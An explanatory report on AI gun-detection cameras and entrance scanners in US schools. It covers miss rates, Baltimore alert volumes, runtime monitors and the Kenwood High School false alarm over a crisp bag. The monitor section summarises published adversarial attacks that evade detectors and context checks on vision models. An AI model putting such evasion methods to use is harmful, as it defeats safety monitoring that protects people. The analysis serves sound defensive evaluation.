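On either account, a second detector on the same video would probably have missed the gun too. A camera with a closer or clearer view might have captured it, but the shooting lasted 17 seconds, so an alert at that point would have left little time to act. A scanner at the entrance could have detected the gun earlier, because it can detect a weapon inside a bag. The school had no metal detectors, which critics told Undark would probably have found the gun. Days after the shooting, the district installed walk-through scanners from Evolv, and it later approved weapons detection technology for all its high schools.

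Cameras and entrance scanners fail for different reasons. A weapon passed through a window avoids the scanner but may later appear on camera, while one that stays in a bag never appears on camera. To calculate the combined miss rate, a school has to include the places and moments that each system doesn't cover. Suppose the scanners miss 10% of guns and the software misses 10% of guns drawn on camera, but only 40% of guns are ever drawn on camera. The cameras then miss 64% of all guns. If the two systems' errors are independent, together they miss 6.4% of guns, rather than the 1% that multiplying the two 10% rates would give.

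Such combinations seem to be uncommon. Education Week reports that 6.2% of US high schools and 4.2% of middle schools check students with metal detectors every day.

### Scanner alerts in Baltimore

Entrance checks can create a lot of work. In Baltimore's city high schools, scanners alert on roughly 30% of 14,000 daily entries. School officials told a council hearing that the scanners are spread over 27 schools, according to CBS News. That averages about 156 alerts per school each morning. If each alert took half a minute to resolve, staff at an average school would spend a combined 78 minutes a morning on them. Nearly all the alerts were for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers.

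Two reports of the hearing differ on what the figures describe and what the scanners found. CBS News presents the 14,000 entries and the 30% as current, and reports that the scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only used at school* attributes the figures to a pilot and reports that the scanners found no guns, which does not rule out knives.

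An earlier pilot in six schools found ten weapons in more than 73,000 scans, which produced more than 17,500 alerts, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*. The article quotes the district as saying that weapons made up 1% of alerts, but ten out of 17,500 is about 0.06%.

The district's chief of staff suggested that the scanners find few weapons because they deter students from bringing them. That is possible, but the scanners would also find few weapons if they missed many. Alert counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but staged entries with a recorded test item could. There is some evidence of misses elsewhere. Parker and Pryce, in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*, write that two men brought firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, when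 it was using Evolv scanners.

The alert rate also depends on what people carry and probably on the settings. Parker and Pryce report that in a pilot in New York's subway, Evolv's scanner produced 118 false alarms in about 3,000 searches, or roughly 4%, and found 12 knives and no guns. Subway passengers may have carried fewer laptops than students do.

Raising an alert when either the scanner or the camera detects a gun is tolerable at a school entrance because the student and the bag are both there, so a quick search can settle most alerts without calling the police. The Baltimore district describes this human check as part of a layered approach. Requiring a camera to confirm each scanner alert would remove nearly all the false alarms, but also every true alert for a gun inside a bag.

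With so many harmless alerts, staff may come to expect a laptop and stop searching once they find one, even though the same bag could also hold a weapon. Scanning the bag again without the laptop would show whether anything else in it triggers an alert.

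## Watching the deployed model and checking its alarms

A security team can gather evidence about the detector while it is in use, in addition to the evidence about the scene that second sensors and cameras provide. Software can check its results for signs of an attack, staff can count its alarms and test it with objects it should find, and reviewers can look at the images it flags.

### Software that checks each result

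A runtime monitor runs beside the deployed detector and flags inputs or outputs that look wrong. PercepGuard, for example, compares an object's label with its movement. Other monitors use the whole image, the part of the image that produced the result, or the objects nearby.

The simplest kind measures how far a new frame is from the training pictures. It describes each picture by a set of numbers and works out how unusual each one is:

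distance² = ((*a* − mean of *a*) ÷ *s*ₐ)² + ((*b* − mean of *b*) ÷ *s*_b)² + …

Here *s* is the standard deviation, the typical spread of that number over the training pictures. Suppose there are two numbers: *a* measures sharp edges, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and *b* measures brightness, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A busy frame with values of 28 and 60 has a distance of 2.2, and a foggy one with values of 6 and 45 has a distance of 3.5, so a monitor with its limit at 3 would flag only the foggy one. Real monitors take hundreds of numbers from inside the network and allow for many of them rising and falling together.

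Such a monitor can warn staff about fog, a dirty lens or a new camera unlike those in the training set. It is less useful against spoofing, because a patch that covers 1% of the frame may barely change numbers that describe the whole picture, and a replica gun is an ordinary object. If the limit is set so that 1% of normal frames exceed it, a camera checked once a minute also produces about 14 false warnings a day.

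An attacker who knows about the monitor can design a pattern that stays within its limit. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten published methods of detecting attacked images by accounting for each method when computing the attack. They changed pixels digitally to fool image classifiers, so the result doesn't give a success rate for printed patterns. But it is a good reason to distrust any monitor that nobody has tested against attacks designed to evade it.

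SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino described in 2018, checks whether a small region of a picture controls its label. It uses the network's gradients to find the region that contributed most to the label, cuts it out, pastes it onto a set of clean pictures, and counts how many of them get the same label. As a control, it pastes noise of the same shape and measures how confident the network remains, because a large cut-out can change the label just by covering the picture. If a small cut-out changes nearly every label and the noise changes almost none, the cut-out is probably an adversarial patch. Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet also withstood adaptive attackers, who designed patches against its individual steps.

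The method is hard to apply to a gun detector. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so a small region that overrides everything else is suspicious. A detector is supposed to find a gun in any scene, so a real gun pasted onto 100 clean pictures should produce 100 gun detections, just as a patch would. With 100 clean pictures and 100 controls, each check also needs 200 extra runs of the network, which is practical for a few alerts a day but not for every frame.

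Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) built *X-Detect* for shops with smart trolleys, which use a camera to identify each product a customer puts in. A thief could stick a patch on an expensive product so that the detector labels it as a cheap one. X-Detect cuts the object out of the picture and compares it with stored examples of each product. It also alters the scene, for example by blurring it, to see whether the detector's label changes. It can show staff the stored examples that led to a warning, so they can judge the warning more easily.

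The physical test used 17 patches and 1,700 videos of attacks. Hofman and colleagues report that X-Detect worked in real time, detected attacks better than earlier methods, and gave no false warnings. They also tested adaptive attacks. But a shopping trolley is an unusually easy setting, because the camera is close to the product and the shop has pictures of everything it sells. A pistol 13 pixels wide would give X-Detect little to compare with stored examples. The test also can't rule out a low rate of false warnings. Even after 1,000 independent harmless scenes without one, the true rate could be 0.3%. That would mean 9,000 false warnings a day in the hypothetical network of 5,000 cameras, which records 3 million camera-minutes daily.

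*Connecting the Dots* (2020) introduced SCEME, a program that checks whether an object fits its surroundings. It is based on the idea that people notice objects that are out of place. SCEME builds a profile of how each object relates to the other objects and to the scene. Each class has its own autoencoder, trained to reproduce the profiles of normal objects in that class. If a patch makes the detector label a stop sign as a sofa, the "sofa" autoencoder reproduces the profile badly, because sofas don't normally stand beside traffic lights, and SCEME gives a warning.

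SCEME's area under the curve (AUC), the measure also reported for the X-ray classifier, was above 0.95 in most tests on two standard photograph collections. A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. If the suspicion scores of attacked and normal objects follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the attacked objects when it is set to flag 1% of normal ones. It catches about 22% when set to flag 0.1%.

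Yin and colleagues later attacked this kind of check in *ADC* (2021), computing changes to the picture to fool the detector and pass the context check at once. The changes fooled the detector more than 85% of the time in most tests, and evaded the context check more than 80% of the time.

Context is also a poor guide to whether a weapon detection is real, because even a real gun is out of place in a school corridor. A monitor that dismissed out-of-place detections would dismiss real guns, which are the most important to catch. It could safely add a note for the reviewer instead, or flag a harmless label that doesn't fit the scene, such as a teddy bear where a passenger should be.

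### Counting alarms per camera

Alarm counts can reveal a flood of false alarms without any analysis of the images. If alarms occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a day, the chance of exactly *k* in one day follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

If a camera averages 4 alarms a day, the chance of 12 or more in one day is 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100. A single camera would have a day like that by chance about once in three years, so staff should find out what changed. On a large site with many cameras, chance will produce such a day much sooner. The table shows how often normal cameras would set off a warning at different limits.

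| Alarms in a day that trigger a warning | Chance for one normal camera | Warnings from 200 normal cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.1% | 10 a day |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | 1.6 a day |
| 12 or more | 0.09% | one every 5 or 6 days |
| 15 or more | 0.002% | one every 8 months |

Real alarms come in clusters, so these figures are too optimistic. If rain raises a camera's average from 4 alarms a day to 10, the camera will produce 12 or more alarms on 30% of rainy days. A useful monitor therefore compares a camera with its own record in similar weather and at similar hours. A high count could come from a puddle, a new bench, a poster or a deliberate campaign, so staff have to look at the images to find the cause.

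Counting alarms can't reveal a single missed intruder. Nearly all of the camera's 4 daily alarms are false, and an intruder whose hiding attack succeeds adds nothing to the count. Even a day with no alarms is weak evidence of trouble, because such a day occurs by chance about every 55 days. Two such days in a row are stronger evidence, since the chance of that is only about 1 in 3,000, but they suggest a broken camera or a changed setting rather than one person who got past.

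Gun detectors produce too few alarms for this method to work on single cameras. A lawyer suing the Baltimore County school system says its detectors raise 12 false alarms a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The state inspector general counts 9,500 cameras on the system, The Baltimore Banner reports. At that rate, each camera raises a false alarm about once in two years. A working camera has a 96% chance of staying silent for a month, so a dead one would look normal for a very long time.

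Adding up alarms across cameras helps, as long as the groups aren't too large. If the county averages 12 alarms a day, a total of 25 would occur by chance about once in four years. But five extra alarms at one school would raise the county total only to about 17, which chance alone reaches on one day in ten. At the school itself, where the usual count is zero, five alarms in a day would stand out.

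### Moved cameras and known objects

A camera can stop covering its zone while its picture still looks normal on a busy wall of monitors. Software can detect that a camera has turned by comparing the positions of fixed landmarks, such as door frames and signs, with a reference picture. On the example camera used earlier (*F* = 960 pixels), a turn of two degrees shifts the centre of the picture by about 34 pixels. This is 35 cm at a distance of ten metres, enough to move the edge of a forbidden zone from the track to the platform. To detect a covered or badly focused lens, the software can measure how much fine detail is left in the picture. It can also warn when the frame rate falls.

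These checks cover the camera but not the detector. At Willesden Green, the cameras worked while a faulty graphics processor kept alerts from reaching the dashboard. Staff can find such failures most directly by putting a known, harmless object in front of the camera and seeing whether the expected alert arrives. A guard can walk through a closed zone at the start of each shift, and staff can reuse the test bags and training replicas from a staged trial, giving the police the same advance notice.

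The longer the interval between checks, the longer a failure can go unnoticed. With weekly checks, a failure that occurs at a random moment goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. One failed check doesn't prove a fault, because a working detector sometimes misses the object. If it finds the object 95% of the time, a round of 200 working cameras will produce about ten failed checks. If staff repeat each failed check under the same conditions and the errors are independent, about one working camera will fail both checks every two rounds.

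Recording the detector's score is better than recording only a pass or a fail. A test bag that scores 0.90 in January, 0.82 in March and 0.74 in May passes every time at a threshold of 0.7, but staff can see the decline and clean the lens or call the supplier before a test fails.

American airports show what can happen when security equipment isn't checked regularly in service. Their body scanners, which look for items under passengers' clothes, use a different technology from cameras but also combine a machine with a person. In 2015, according to Defense Daily, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that officers using the scanners at eight airports had failed to detect hidden threat items 96% of the time. A later report found that the Transportation Security Administration still wasn't monitoring whether the machines kept their ability to detect non-metallic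 items. HSToday reports that 962 of the scanners are in use at 340 airports. The 96% figure doesn't separate the machines' errors from the officers', but passenger alarms alone would not have revealed either kind of error.

A known-object check measures how well the system detects objects when no one is trying to fool it. A camera that detects a guard in uniform every morning may still miss the same guard in a shirt patterned to fool the detector. To measure the effect of spoofing, the team needs a staged trial that compares spoofed visits with matched controls.

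### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly holding a gun. He had been eating Doritos and was waiting for a lift home from football practice. Nobody was spoofing the system, but the case is relevant because armed police came even though several people looked at the alert and some of them judged it correctly.

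Omnilert's monitoring team saw the image first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the team passed it to the district within seconds (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools, except for the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit.

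| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, for a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

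The resource officer had called the local precinct because it was after school hours. According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. According to the complaint, as quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, one officer told the students, "AI is not the best."

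CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline, the company's statement and the lawsuit all place it about two minutes after the alert. The police therefore arrived about 17 minutes after the people responsible had decided there was no threat.

The principal's role is disputed. The district said she didn't know the safety office had cleared the alert, while the students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation. According to the inspector general, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach safety staff and the police had told her they had cleared the grounds. According to the complaint, she also sent the resource officer a screenshot. UA.News' *US students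 sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, reports that her message acknowledged the object "might not" be a weapon. The arriving officers received the request as a report of a person with a weapon.

### What the software reacted to

Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. Omnilert's spokesman blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colours and the way the student held it. The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. Its report describes an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. The student said he put the empty bag in his pocket before the police came. When officers showed him the picture, he thought it looked like a bag of crisps.

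These accounts overlap, since the company also mentioned how he held the bag. Preventing a repeat depends on what caused the error. If it was the bag's colour and shine, the supplier could add pictures of snack bags to its training set. If it was the way he held it, those pictures would do little, and a phone or a set of keys held the same way might trigger the same alert. The company didn't release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't test either explanation.

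According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint puts the software's confidence at 90%. If that is right, raising the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8 would not have stopped the alert. The figure also shows why staff shouldn't treat a detector's score as the probability that an alert is real. Only a small share of the county's alerts have needed the police.

### The inspector general's findings

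The inspector general's office investigated after several complaints and sent its findings to the district in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner's report on the findings covers four subjects.

- Accuracy: staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.
- Distribution: fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. On a phone, anyone who zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the text message that cancelled the alert.
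- Training: the district said that it had trained administrators in person before it switched the system on, but it had no attendance records, so investigators couldn't confirm this. It had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. UA.News reports that the principal had received none.
- Bias: the office found none, on the grounds that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender.

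According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites the inspector general's report in claiming that more than 99% of alerts were false. This claim is close to the first finding but not identical, because an alert for a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol might need no police response even though the software had found a gun or something made to look like one. The French committee's distinction between technical and operational false positives would be useful here. Either way, the figure fits the base-rate formula, but it doesn't measure how many guns the system would miss.

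The finding on bias does not rule out unequal error rates. A detector that takes no account of race can still make more errors with dark skin in poor light if its training pictures or the camera's exposure favour lighter skin. Ruling that out would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students. All four students are Black, and the grandfather of the one the software flagged still believes that race played a part, including in the principal's decision.

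The office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in Omnilert's app rather than in text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. It also warned, according to WMAR-2 News, that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators and its police partners that month.

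### The company's reply and the lawsuit

Omnilert first defended the result, calling the alert a "false positive" but saying that the system had responded as designed, according to The Baltimore Sun (2025). The superintendent at the time said much the same, because the software is meant to flag possible guns for people to check. This is a fair description of the software, but it doesn't settle whether the whole procedure worked, including the text messages, the recipients and the telephone call to the precinct.

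The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers. The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the school system and the police declined to comment.

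Omnilert was more apologetic in its reply to the lawsuit, telling WMAR-2 News that what the students went through "should not have happened". It said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But the system sent the cancellation as a separate message, which was easy to miss, and nothing prevented a recipient from acting on the original. A safer design would mark the image itself as cancelled whenever somebody opens it, so that even a screenshot would carry the warning.

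### Review as a component that can fail

The Kenwood failure came from sending an unconfirmed alert to people whose job was not to judge it. The reviewers weren't overwhelmed, since at 12 alerts a day and half a minute each, the whole county's alerts would take six minutes. The district says other staff received alerts only for awareness. If each recipient has a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 14% with 15 recipients and about 5% with five.

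If the list of recipients is cut too far, a real alert might reach nobody who is awake and near a phone. A better arrangement is to send every alert to two or three reviewers on duty, and only the confirmed ones to everyone else. The police should also be able to look up an alert's current status before they send officers, no matter who calls them.

A second reviewer helps most when they have different evidence. At Kenwood, Omnilert's team forwarded the alert after looking at an image. The district's staff also received a short video and the camera's location, and they cancelled the alert. The video may have made the difference, though neither the company nor the district has said so. Extra footage may also have made the difference in the clarinet case.

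Rare threats also make it hard to tell whether reviewers are paying attention. If fewer than 1% of alerts need a response, someone who cancelled every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. A district can't detect this inattention from its cancellation record, but it could measure it by occasionally adding a test alert with a staged picture of a gun, as airports do with threat image projection, under a supervisor who can stop the alert from going further. One test a week gives 52 a year, and even if reviewers catch all 52, their true miss rate could still be nearly 6%.

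Human review works best against spoofing when the detector's mistake would be obvious to a person. A reviewer can recognise a snack bag, an oddly coloured turtle or a poster of a man on a wall, and a few seconds of video will show that the man never moves. Review works less well against a good replica gun, because the image may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a real one. The reviewer can then only treat the threat as real or look for other evidence, such as footage from another camera or a report from staff at the scene.

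Reviewers can't correct a miss, because they only see images that raised an alarm. If the software finds 90% of guns and reviewers confirm 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Perfect reviewers would raise this to 90%, but if a spoof cuts the software's detection rate to 20%, the system can't catch more than 20%. Staff could also check a random sample of video that raised no alarm, but watching 500 minutes a day from the hypothetical network would cover only one camera-minute in 6,000. That is enough to reveal a frequent error, such as overlooking people in dark coats, but the sample would almost certainly not include the one minute in which a spoof hid a gun.

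Councilman Julian Jones also mentioned the Antioch High School shooting when he asked for a review of the Kenwood alert, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Omnilert's software had not raised an alarm at Antioch, so reviewers had no alert to check.
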